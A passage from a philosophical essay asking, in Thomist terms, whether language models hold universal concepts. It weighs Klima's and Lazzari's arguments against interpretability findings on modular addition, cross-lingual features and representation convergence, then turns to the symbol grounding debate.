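The philosopher Gyula Klima, whom Lazzari quotes, starts from the same link between universals and immateriality but argues in the opposite direction. He holds that a computer processes everything in a material medium, so what it processes can only be universal in a secondary way, "riding on the universality of our primarily universal, human concepts". Lazzari's imaginary defender replies that nobody has ever observed a human intellect either. Thomists infer it from what people do, even though speech also involves a great deal of brain activity. The defender concludes that if a chatbot does the same thing, Thomists should draw the same inference, even though it runs on circuits.

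Both sides agree that whatever grasps universals must have an immaterial power. They disagree about whether it is more certain that a computer is only material or that it predicates. Klima's side has the advantage that people designed and built computers, and their plans included nothing immaterial. The defender can answer that parents do not make their child's intellect either. In the usual Thomist view, God creates it directly, and Lemoine asked who he was to tell God where to put souls. This answer is consistent, but it means that a machine would have an intellect only if God gave it one, and predication would be the only evidence that he had.

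Lazzari also draws on the philosopher Eleonore Stump's work on emergence to argue that a new kind of power is a sign of a new kind of thing. In *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics*, Stump (2013) gives the example of a water molecule. Its charge is unevenly distributed, which lets it form the weak bonds with other molecules that give water its strong surface tension. Separate hydrogen and oxygen atoms could not form these bonds, even with their powers added together. For Aquinas, the power comes from a new substantial form, the form that makes something the kind of substance it is, and the atoms lose the organisation they had before. An axe, by contrast, weighs only what its head and handle weigh together, and its iron and wood remain what they were.

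No transistor predicates anything of a subject, and predication does not look like a sum of what transistors do. Someone who holds that a model has more than borrowed meaning can therefore claim that a chatbot has a new power of the kind that calls for a new form. Stump's distinction between substances and artifacts counts against this claim, because the silicon and copper in a server remain silicon and copper, as the iron in an axe remains iron. A mechanical clock also keeps time although none of its gears does, and nobody concludes that the clock is a new substance.

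Stump also contrasts Aquinas's view with what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence. In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole is too complicated for any simple explanation, but someone could still derive it from the parts by working through every step. This describes a language model well, since anyone with the weights, the prompt and an enormous amount of time could calculate the probability of each possible next token with pencil and paper.

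Even if a chatbot were a new substance, that would not make any of its powers immaterial. Water and the magnet, the latter Aquinas's own example, both have new powers and are wholly material. Stump's work could help show that a model is more than its parts, but the second premise would have to establish everything else.

The argument's main weakness is that "predicates" can mean two things. If it means producing sentences that attach a predicate to a subject, chatbots certainly predicate, but so does a program that puts random names into "Shakespeare was born in 1564", and that program knows no universals. If it means attributing a quality to a thing, the first premise is plausible, but the dispute is over whether chatbots do that. Lazzari rejects the argument, denying the first and third premises chiefly because a chatbot has never drawn universals from things outside language. He took a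 similar position in a lecture in Houston (Lazzari 2025).

A better version would rely on what a speaker can do with a predicate over many cases. Lazzari mentions tourists who have memorised a few phrases in a foreign language, and a toddler who repeats "yes" to get food. None of them is really predicating, and one sign is that they cannot use the words to say anything else. A model can apply "boils at about 91 °C" to water in a town that no one had named when the model's training ended, and give a different figure for a town at another altitude. A universal concept is meant to cover new instances, so this is some evidence that the model has one. It is not proof, because the model might get the same results from many narrower rules, which a person could discover only by examining the model's internal workings.

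### Could training do for a model what God does for an angel?

A child abstracts universal concepts from things it has sensed. Aquinas's angels do not, because they receive their intelligible species from God. If a model has universal concepts, it did not abstract them from sensed things either, but training might have supplied them in a similar way.

Kainz's paper for the 20th World Congress of Philosophy, *Artificial Intelligence and Angelology*, pointed out parallels between computers and Aquinas's angels long before today's chatbots. In a later version, Kainz (2011) compared an angel's innate species to the operating system that comes with a computer. Chua (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology*, replied to the earlier paper that angels and computers know in quite different ways. An angel that understands what a lion is sees at once everything that follows from it.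 A computer has to work through a sequence of steps, and a better computer only does so faster.

Chua's answer shows that computers do not know things as angels do, but he was not writing about training, and his answer does not rule out infused species in a model. People do not know things as angels do either. Chua quotes a passage from *On Truth* in which Aquinas says that human beings reach the truth by investigating and moving from one thing to another. People still have intelligible species, so the fact that a model works in steps does not show that it has none.

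An essay by a philosopher in Public Discourse (2024) goes further and denies that language models reason in steps. It argues that they have no purposes of their own and do not aim to grasp the world, but only combine what people have written about it. It also compares their output to the speech of angels, who in Aquinas's view do not really speak to people but only imitate the sounds of speech. But an angel that imitates speech understands more than the person listening, so sceptics cannot show that a model lacks understanding just by showing that it imitates speech.

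Lazzari considers the idea that programmers infuse species through training data, and answers that training only correlates parts of the data with one another and involves no grasp of anything as a whole. He may be right, but this is a claim about what training produces, which a description of the training procedure cannot establish.

Aquinas's account of where angels' species come from provides a stronger reply. God can give an angel the species of a lion because he makes lions and knows completely what they are. Chua quotes the Dominican theologian Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange, who describes angels' ideas as participations in God's own creative ideas. Engineers have no such knowledge to pass on, and they give a model text. On the principles of *Question Eleven*, they cannot infuse species into a model by giving it text, just as a teacher cannot infuse them into a pupil, whose own agent intellect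 has to form them. If a model acquires species from its training text, something in the model or its training must do what the agent intellect does for the pupil.

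## Can a trained network hold a universal concept?

Aquinas holds that the agent intellect takes a child's images of particular dogs and produces something that applies to every dog. Gyula Klima argues that nothing material could do this, and he thinks that a computer's universality depends on ours. He also states what a universal concept has to do, so experiments on trained networks can test part of his argument.

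### Klima's argument

Klima (2022), in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural*, starts from four features of human languages. "Generativity" means that a grammar can produce endlessly many expressions from a finite vocabulary. "Compositionality" means that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts. "Productivity" means that speakers can add new simple words whose meanings they don't build from those of other words. "Malleability" means that speakers can give existing words new meanings at will, as Klima does with "malleability", which comes from the Latin for hammer. He grants that an AI system can use a generative and compositional language, but denies that it can use one with all four features.

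Language models look like counterexamples, since they coin names and use new metaphors. Klima could answer that a model that names a window "Orla" has added a word but not a concept, because people already had the concept of a window. He thinks that new simple words depend on new simple concepts, which a mind abstracts from things, and he reduces Aquinas's case for an immaterial intellect to three lines:

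1. If a natural representation is material, it is singular.
2. Some of the intellect's natural representations are universal, and so not singular.
3. So some of the intellect's natural representations are not material.

"Natural" is there to exclude words, since the printed word "dog" is material and applies to all dogs, but only by convention.

Klima supports premise 1 by contrasting concepts with sense perception. When someone looks at a dog, the layout of the scene determines which receptors fire in the retina, so the eye encodes the dog's size and place in its own spatial features. Those details make the perception one of this dog, here and now. Because a universal concept has to leave them out, Klima infers that the concept must exist in something with no spatial features of its own, and only an immaterial thing has none.

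The philosopher Robert Pasnau accuses Aquinas of a "content fallacy", the mistake of inferring what a thought is like from what it is about. A thought about something heavy need not be heavy, and likewise a thought about all dogs need not be immaterial. Klima (2016), in *From Semantics to the Philosophy of Mind*, replies that Aquinas's argument need not commit this fallacy. The 2022 version of the argument is meant to avoid it by starting from how a medium encodes information, so its success depends on whether every material medium encodes information as a retina does.

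If the argument works, all the information in a computer is only "secondarily universal", and a computer can never form a new concept of its own. Klima kept to this position in his 2025 lecture *What Can We Learn from Aquinas About AI?*, where he also described artificial general intelligence as a potentially powerful tool for human understanding.

James Ross and Edward Feser claim that no physical process determines which function it computes. They argue that everything an adding machine does in its finite working life fits addition, but also fits countless functions that differ from addition only in cases the machine never reaches. They hold that a person who adds is definitely adding, and conclude that human thinking cannot be wholly physical.

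### Buridan's horse and a picture of an egg

John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, rejected premise 1. According to *Aquinas vs. Buridan on the Universality of Human Concepts* (Klima, 2022), both he and Aquinas rejected Plato's separate universals and held that words are universal only because concepts are. But Buridan saw no reason why a bodily power could not be universal too. A thirsty horse wants water in general, not some particular water, so it drinks whatever water it finds first. Fire heats anything near it.

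Klima answers that Buridan confuses universality with indifference. A bucket of water will put out any small fire, but water has no concept of fire. The horse needs only to perceive each bucket of water to respond to them all in the same way.

A snapshot of an egg makes the same point. Nobody could tell from the picture alone which egg it shows, since many eggs look alike. It is still a picture of one egg, as a record of the time and place would confirm, and it carries no information about a marble egg that happens to look the same. Blurring the picture would only make it a vaguer picture of that egg. Klima contrasts it with the formula for an ellipsoid:

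x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c² = 1

Different values of *a*, *b* and *c* give every shape of this type, including shapes that no egg has ever had. (Real eggs are blunter at one end, but that does not affect the argument.) Klima therefore holds that abstraction must gain information as well as lose it, since the resulting concept has to cover things of the same kind that the knower has never met.

Klima also thinks that Buridan is inconsistent. Buridan says that sight perceives a white thing as singular because it cannot separate the whiteness from the thing's size and location. According to Klima, this nearly amounts to premise 1. But Buridan attributes the singular perception only to sight's failure to separate them, and leaves open whether some other material power could succeed. Klima needs the further claim that matter itself prevents the separation, which Buridan denies.

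### A network trained on part of a table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network small enough for them to work out its method in full. They trained it on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 equals 7, because 120 is 7 more than 113.

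The complete table has 113 × 113, or 12,769, entries. The researchers trained the network on a random 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, reports about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the symbols shows that 5 comes after 4.

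Early in training, the network gave the right answers for the pairs it had trained on but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it also got nearly 100 per cent of the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by turning round circles. Suppose that each number lies 14/113 of a turn further round a circle than the number before it. Leaving out complete turns, 100 lies at 44/113 and 20 lies at 54/113. Together they make 98/113, which is exactly where 7 lies. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities found in school textbooks:

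cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's place on the circle and the total. The correct answer, 7, gets the highest possible score, 1, but 15 lies only 1/113 of a turn away on this circle and scores .998. The network separates such close scores by using five circles with steps of different sizes.

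| Step, in 113ths of a turn | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | .998 |
| 35 | 1 | −.990 |
| 41 | 1 | .819 |
| 42 | 1 | .986 |
| 52 | 1 | −.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Unlike this table, the trained network weights the five circles unequally, but the principle is the same. To check their account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five step sizes made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the prediction error by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse.

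They also traced how the method developed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The circles formed between then and about pass 9,400, although the network still answered new pairs poorly. Training then removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs rose sharply. The researchers attribute much of this to weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours a method that works with small ones. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network only memorised.

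### Whether the network meets Klima's test

A network that has only memorised its training pairs is like an album of snapshots. By the end of training, it has something more like the formula, which also covers 8,939 pairs that were not in its training data. The network gained the general method before it lost the memorised answers, and this order also fits Klima's description of abstraction. Yet training only adjusted numbers in a machine, and Klima says that no amount of reworking material records could produce this result.

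His reason for premise 1 does not apply to this network. The retina uses its own layout to encode where a dog is, but the location of the values for 7 on a chip encodes nothing about 7. The network would give the same answers if someone moved it to another computer.

Klima also appeals to causal history. The snapshot shows one particular egg because light from that egg produced it, and he thinks any material record remains tied to its sources in this way. The circles also have a causal history, but it involves thousands of pairs. If the circles represent only those pairs, it is hard to see why they give the right answers for other pairs.

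Buridan's horse is also a poor comparison, because the horse treats all water alike, while the network gives different, correct answers to different pairs.

A Thomist can object that this test is too weak. A kitchen balance correctly compares two bags of flour it has never held before, and it has no concepts. Covering new cases therefore can't be enough for having a universal concept, even if Klima is right that every universal concept covers them. The network acquired its method from examples, whereas someone designed the balance. That difference makes the network a better test of what matter can acquire, but it doesn't make the method a concept.

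The network also has only 113 number symbols, whereas Klima says that a universal concept applies to a potential infinity of things. A child who understands how clocks wrap round can work out what would happen on a clock with 200 hours. The network cannot take that question as input, so researchers would have to train another one.

Ross and Feser's claim applies here, although their usual point about cases the machine never reaches has little force, because a network can work through all 12,769 pairs. The claim applies because the network's workings determine the pattern of additions but not which symbol means one. If someone doubled every label, so that the symbol for 1 stood for 2 and the symbol for 60 stood for 7, every entry in the table would still be correct. Multiplying the labels by any other number from 1 to 112 would also preserve the table. The researchers decided which symbol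 means one, and in this respect the network's universality depends on theirs.

Klima can add that the researchers used their own concept of addition to produce the table. This point supports his conclusion about machines more than it supports premise 1, because even if people put the pattern into the examples, a material system extracted it and applied it to new cases.

The most direct defence of premise 1 is that the network's states do not represent anything, and only seem to because people read them as numbers. Another is that any state of a machine is singular because it is one state, in one place, at one time. But Aquinas grants that the intelligible species in one person's intellect is also individual, distinct from the species in anyone else's, and still represents what many things have in common. So an individual thing can represent a universal, though Aquinas says it must be immaterial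 to do so. The modular addition network is evidence against that requirement if its states represent numbers at all.

Other networks have learned similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on pictures of the numbers and found that it also combined repeating patterns using trigonometric identities. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract method underlies the various networks. It also reviews earlier studies in which changing the training settings led to different internal mechanisms. Two people who understand addition may also calculate differently, so this variety is not strong evidence against a shared concept.

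### How language models add

No one trained language models on a complete addition table, so it is more surprising that some of them use circles too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. The researchers found that numbers inside each model lie along a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit.

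Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the spiral by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal state for that number with the state predicted from the spiral for the right one. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points. Inserting the model's own state for the right number raised it by 8.34, and inserting a state predicted from an ordinary polynomial curve raised it by only 3.09.

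GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, and the spiral was a weaker explanation of other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. Someone who knows what a number is does not need a different concept for numbers from 100 up. Later models calculate far better than these three, but higher accuracy alone would not show that they have a single concept of number.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different mixture of methods in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given 36 + 59, one part of the model estimates that the total is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the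 model has to supply the year. If the year before a journal's first volume ends in 9, its thirty-sixth volume comes out in a year ending in 5. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

This is a good example of one internal pattern covering very different instances, but the pattern is part of a memorised one-digit addition table, which looks less like a grasp of addition than the circles do. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as schools teach. For Aquinas, a person's explanation of addition should come from the same understanding that guides the adding. The model seems to have learned its explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, separately from its method of calculation, which came from whatever worked in training.

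### Small, *petit* and 小

Aquinas held that words vary between languages but the conceptions they express do not. A pattern that is active for the English, French and Chinese words for "small" is therefore a better candidate for a concept than one that is active for a single word.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such patterns by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in those three languages. They replaced part of the model with a more readable approximation containing 30 million features, traced which features led to the answer, and grouped them by meaning. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active for all three prompts.

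They then replaced the features for "opposite" in the original model with the features for "synonym", which they had found using an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language without changing the rest of the task.

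In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The features for "capital" worked with either state, much as a predicate can apply to different subjects.

Lindsey and colleagues report several limits to their work. Only 10 of the 27 features were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three languages. To turn opposites into synonyms, they had to set the new features at six times their normal strength. English is also favored, since the shared features for "large" often have a stronger direct link to English words than to words in other languages. Their tracing method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes.

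Studies of other models support the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found features for number, gender and tense that two models use across many languages. Removing only the multilingual features reduced the accuracy of programs that classify words by these properties almost to chance. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that shared features develop even when the training text has no English or no dominant language, so they are not just representations of English words.

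*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, examines which internal patterns a model can both report and reason with. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it identifies a direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word now or later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. Across 14 categories, including animals and countries, such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

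The researchers then built a fuller representation of each concept from the model's activity when a user asks about it. The word-related part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in this representation. Swapping that part alone succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping all the rest. Anthropic's summary of the research says that once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped the model from using these patterns, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning.

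A pattern that is available for many different statements does one of the things a concept does. But the researchers selected these patterns for their effect on the model's output, so we should expect them to affect its answers. Because the patterns are tied to particular words, they are also less like Aquinas's inner word, which belongs to no language. The features that English, French and Chinese share are closer to it in that respect.

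### Do separately trained models agree?

If networks trained on different data organised things in the same way, that would suggest they had learned something about the things themselves. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the claim that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was spurious, because larger networks score higher on widely used measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. They compared 204 pairs of models, each with one language model and one vision model,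 on 1,024 captioned pictures.

After the correction, most of the evidence for overall similarity disappeared. On one widely used measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation stayed at about 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred. Better language models match vision models more closely in which things are close together, though not in how far apart they are.

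Gröger and colleagues call their version the "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis". The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*, so the result does not confirm his theory of forms. Later papers dispute how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some large-scale relations also survive the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the results conflict because the measures test for stronger and weaker kinds of agreement.

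For Klima, two things can be close together in a model's representations without being of the same kind. A vision model may well place a photograph of a marble egg near a photograph of a hen's egg, but a concept of eggs has to exclude the marble one. The agreement between models is evidence that they pick up real similarities, but Aquinas thinks animals can do that too, without universal concepts.

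### A rule and a grasp of what a thing is

The main Thomist reply to all these experiments is that having a rule that covers every case of a thing is not the same as grasping what the thing is. Later in his study of the inner word, Lonergan discusses Aristotle's puzzle about what a definition should include. The definition of a syllable has to mention letters, but not whether they are in wax or ink. The definition of a circle does not mention its segments, although they are parts of the circle. Aristotle warned against looking for a simple rule to decide such cases. Lonergan suggests that intelligence itself, "the fashioner of all rules", decides them, rather than any rule or set of rules.

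Training resembles this sorting. It kept the circles in the modular addition network and discarded the memorised answers. But the engineers chose the measure of error and the weight decay that made this happen, and on Lonergan's view, the intelligence lies in choosing a procedure that will keep the right things. In his lecture *Can a Machine Understand?* (Bogardus, 2026), the philosopher Tomás Bogardus similarly holds that knowledge requires rational insight and a responsibility to truth, which statistical prediction does not supply.

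Evidence could affect this reply if its defenders said what someone who grasps a concept can do that a system that only follows a rule cannot. They might propose extending addition from a clock with 113 hours to a clock of any size, or recognising that a familiar rule no longer applies and saying why. A network trained on one table fails the first test, but a language model can at least state the general rule for any clock, so researchers could test whether it relies on the same features for clocks of unfamiliar sizes. If a Thomist would still deny that the model grasped anything after it passed every such test, the reply no longer depends on what models do, but on the argument that understanding is immaterial, and so on premise 1.

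### Whether the researcher supplies the universal

Another Thomist reply is that researchers read the universal into the network when they name its features. Lindsey and colleagues call a feature "opposite" after reading passages in which it is active and seeing what the passages have in common. On this view, the universal is already in the researchers' minds, and the network has only a number that rises and falls.

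Research on modular multiplication shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Networks learn multiplication on a 113-hour clock as well as they learn addition, but their method long looked messy. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that researchers had been using mathematical tools suited to addition. Tools suited to multiplication revealed a simple method. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 on this clock, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 7 is 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. A network can therefore multiply by converting the numbers to exponents and adding them on a circle.

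The researchers could not see what such a network was doing until they had the right concept, so their description depended on them. But the networks were already giving the right answers. The researchers discovered the method, much as Ventris discovered the meaning of the Linear B tablets, although no scribe had put the method in the networks.

The experiments that change features support the same conclusion. Labelling a group of features "synonym" cannot make a French prompt produce a French synonym. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so the results could have proved them wrong. The agreement between separately trained models is further evidence because nobody specified which items should be neighbours, although people did choose the pictures and write the captions.

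A Thomist can accept all this and still say that the features are universal only for someone who understands them. A tree's rings follow a pattern that no botanist put there, yet the tree has no concept of a year. The comparison is imperfect, because the features for "opposite" help a model answer questions about opposites, and the rings have no such use for the tree. Experiments can show that the model has a general pattern and uses it, but not that it understands anything by means of the pattern, unless understanding consists in this kind of use, which Klima and Lonergan both deny.

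## Can learning from words reach the things they name?

A pattern that a language model uses for "small" in three languages could still be only a pattern in how people write, with no connection to small things. In the third objection of *Question Eleven*, Aquinas sets out a similar worry about human pupils, that a teacher's words and other signs cannot teach them anything. If a pupil already knows the things that the signs stand for, the signs teach nothing about them. If not, the pupil cannot understand the signs, because someone who does not know what a stone is cannot know what "stone" means.

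### Stones and head coverings

The dilemma goes back to *On the Teacher*, a dialogue that Augustine wrote in about 389 between himself and his son Adeodatus. Augustine cites a line in the Book of Daniel about three young men who come out of a furnace with their *saraballae* undamaged. A reader who does not know the word can ask what it means, and Augustine supposes that the answer is "head coverings". The answer helps only because the reader has already learned what heads and coverings are by seeing them. Modern translators usually choose "cloaks" or "trousers" instead, and a reader could not correct Augustine's mistake by thinking about heads. Augustine concludes that words can prompt people to look for things but cannot show them the things. He believes the story of the young men because Daniel tells it, but he does not claim to know it.

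On the Blog of the APA, Rituparna Roy and Paula Oliveira e Silva use Augustine's theory of signs to argue that language models handle signs without understanding them. But Augustine's argument applies to human teachers too. If signs never convey knowledge, a teacher's sentence about puppies conveys no more than a model's does, and any difference between teacher and model must lie in what the teacher knows.

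Aquinas replies that the pupil already knows the thing in part. Someone learning what man is must already know what an animal is, or a substance, or at least a being, a concept nobody can lack. A pupil who has never seen a stone but knows what bodies and hardness are can learn that a stone is a hard, lifeless body. Aquinas reads Augustine as denying only that human beings teach from inside the mind, as God does.

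The reply assumes that the pupil has something to start from. According to the same article, the mind grasps its first concepts, such as being and unity, through species that it abstracts from things it has sensed. So Aquinas's defense of teaching covers only pupils who have already sensed something. Written words are also visible, and an intellect that had sensed only ink marks might get the concept of a being from them. It could then learn that a stone is a being but not an ink mark, though it would still be far from knowing what a stone is.

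### Someone born blind

In question 84 of the first part of the *Summa*, Aquinas argues that people have no innate ideas, because someone who lacks a sense also lacks the knowledge that depends on it. A person born blind, for example, has no knowledge of colours. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, Aquinas discusses Aristotle's remark that a blind man might reason about colours. Such a man could correctly argue that scarlet is a red, that every red is a colour, and that scarlet is therefore a colour. Aquinas says that he is using only names and does not understand the thing, and critics say nearly the same about language models.

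The evidence about blind people suggests that Aquinas put this too strongly. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people born with limited vision represent colour concepts, and respond to them, much as sighted people do. Aquinas's reply to the stone objection helps to explain this. A blind woman knows from touch that objects have surfaces and that surfaces differ. Other people can tell her that colour is another way surfaces differ, that sight detects it from a distance, and that orange is closer to red than to green. She still lacks whatever seeing red would add, but it is hard to maintain that she understands nothing about red. Aquinas also admits that people name stones from their effects without knowing their essence, so he treats partial understanding as normal.

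But her success does not show that words alone are enough, because she can draw on her other senses, while a model trained only on text has none. Xu and colleagues point out that what people learn by touch overlaps with what they learn by sight.

### Predication and perception

Lazzari uses this dependence on the senses to answer the argument from predication, which credits chatbots with an immaterial intellect because they say things about subjects. He argues that this leaves out a step, because Aquinas infers an immaterial intellect from the whole process in which people draw universals from particular things outside the mind. Fluent sentences are evidence of an intellect only if they result from that process, which a chatbot that learned from text never began.

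He finds the same requirement in the two philosophers who supplied the argument's first premise. For Sokolowski, "the book is blue" starts in perception. Someone first takes in the book's size, colour and texture together, as aspects of one thing. They then attend to the colour, return to the book, and explicitly take the colour *as* belonging to it. The sentence expresses a structure already present in the experience. On this account, a model that prints "the book is blue" has produced the last stage without going through the earlier ones.

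David Braine argues that a word in the dictionary represents a skill, the ability to use it in an open-ended range of ways that no workable rule can capture. On each occasion, the word has a more particular meaning that depends on its use. Lazzari takes Braine to hold that speakers express something beyond the words, which hearers can then judge true or false. Braine's account gives Lazzari less support than Sokolowski's does, because language models are good at using words flexibly in new contexts and, in describing the skill, Braine does not say that anyone has to acquire it by looking at things.

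### The octopus and the bear

Lazzari's claim that a chatbot cannot get from text to things comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, who were writing about much weaker models, before there were any modern chatbots. They define "form" as anything observable in language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. In their notation,

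M ⊆ E × I

where *E* is the set of expressions, *I* is the set of communicative intents (what speakers are trying to get across), and *M* contains each pair of an expression and an intent that it can serve. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent. Since training text contains expressions but no intents, Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict text has nothing from which to learn the pairs.

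In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, it sends the sort of compliment B used to send. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

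Current models give sensible advice about bears. This counts against the prediction that a system trained on form would fail at such points, although today's models have also had other kinds of training. It also exposes a weakness in the story. The octopus had heard only two people chatting about their days, while human writing as a whole contains a great deal about bears and sticks. So the octopus may have failed because it had too little text, rather than because it had only text. But it would still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and more text would not obviously help with that.

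A philosopher who commented on the Blog of the APA essay objects that stories like the octopus one beg the question. Some philosophers hold that to know what words mean is to master the rules for using them. People may need experience to master those rules, but a machine might master them from text alone. This is a fair objection to treating the octopus story as a proof, but it does not affect Aquinas's position, because he has independent reasons for thinking that words signify by way of concepts.

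Lazzari describes Bender and Koller's argument as very similar to Aquinas's, but Bender and Koller say that text lacks the speaker's intents, while for Aquinas a learner needs the natures of things. In Aquinas's view, a hermit who had never heard anyone speak could know what a coconut is without access to anyone's intents. So Lazzari can borrow Bender and Koller's point that training text consists only of words, but he needs Aquinas to explain why this matters.

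### From dictionaries to vectors

One reply is that what people write depends on what things are like. Vets write that newborn puppies are blind because newborn puppies are blind, and if puppies were born with open eyes, the training text would be different. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites an earlier finding that language models recover parts of the structure of perceived colour from text alone. People also rely on words for most of what they know, and very few of those who know that Antarctica is cold have been there.

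Aquinas can explain how people learn about things they have never encountered. In question 78, he notes that someone who has seen gold and mountains can imagine a golden mountain. Similarly, someone who has felt cold and seen snow can partly understand a description of Antarctica. Both examples recombine what a person has already sensed, so they explain how people learn from testimony, but they don't show that a learner who had sensed nothing could do the same.

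The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 and named it the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on forever without learning what any of them means. Definitions can explain new words through familiar ones, but some words have to get their meaning in another way. In *Language writ large*, Harnad argues that language models lack the sensorimotor capacity people use to connect words with things and combine those words into statements that can be true or false.

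Harnad wrote about symbols, and a language model works with vectors. A vector carries more information than an arbitrary symbol, because its position shows which other words behave similarly. But the closeness of "puppy" to "dog" is still a relation between two vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first circulated in April 2023, ask how such a vector could be about puppies. They begin by separating five things that people call grounding:

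| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Things in the world |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same mind |
| Relational | Other linguistic representations |
| Communicative | What speakers have come to share in conversation |
| Epistemic | A body of knowledge, such as a set of texts |

Only the referential kind reaches beyond representations, so they hold that it is the one that matters. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a model lacks only the senses, because connecting the word "puppy" with a stored picture of a puppy just connects one representation with another. Something still has to make the picture a picture of a puppy.

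Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about a thing through a causal chain leading back to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Text can meet the first condition because puppies affected what the vets wrote. In their view, later training on human ratings can meet the second, much as evolution gave the frog's state the function of tracking flies. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also think some models achieve this in limited domains without ratings, and they decline to say whether models understand language. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

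The second condition is harder to be sure of. Raters sometimes approve confident answers that are wrong, and training then favours states that track what raters believe about puppies. Programs that check answers do not have this fault, but few exist for questions about animals. If the account is right, learning from words can still give a model states that refer to puppies neither it nor its raters ever encountered. But a state can refer to dogs without being a likeness of what dogs are, and Aquinas thinks the child has such a likeness.

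### Rating flowers and justice

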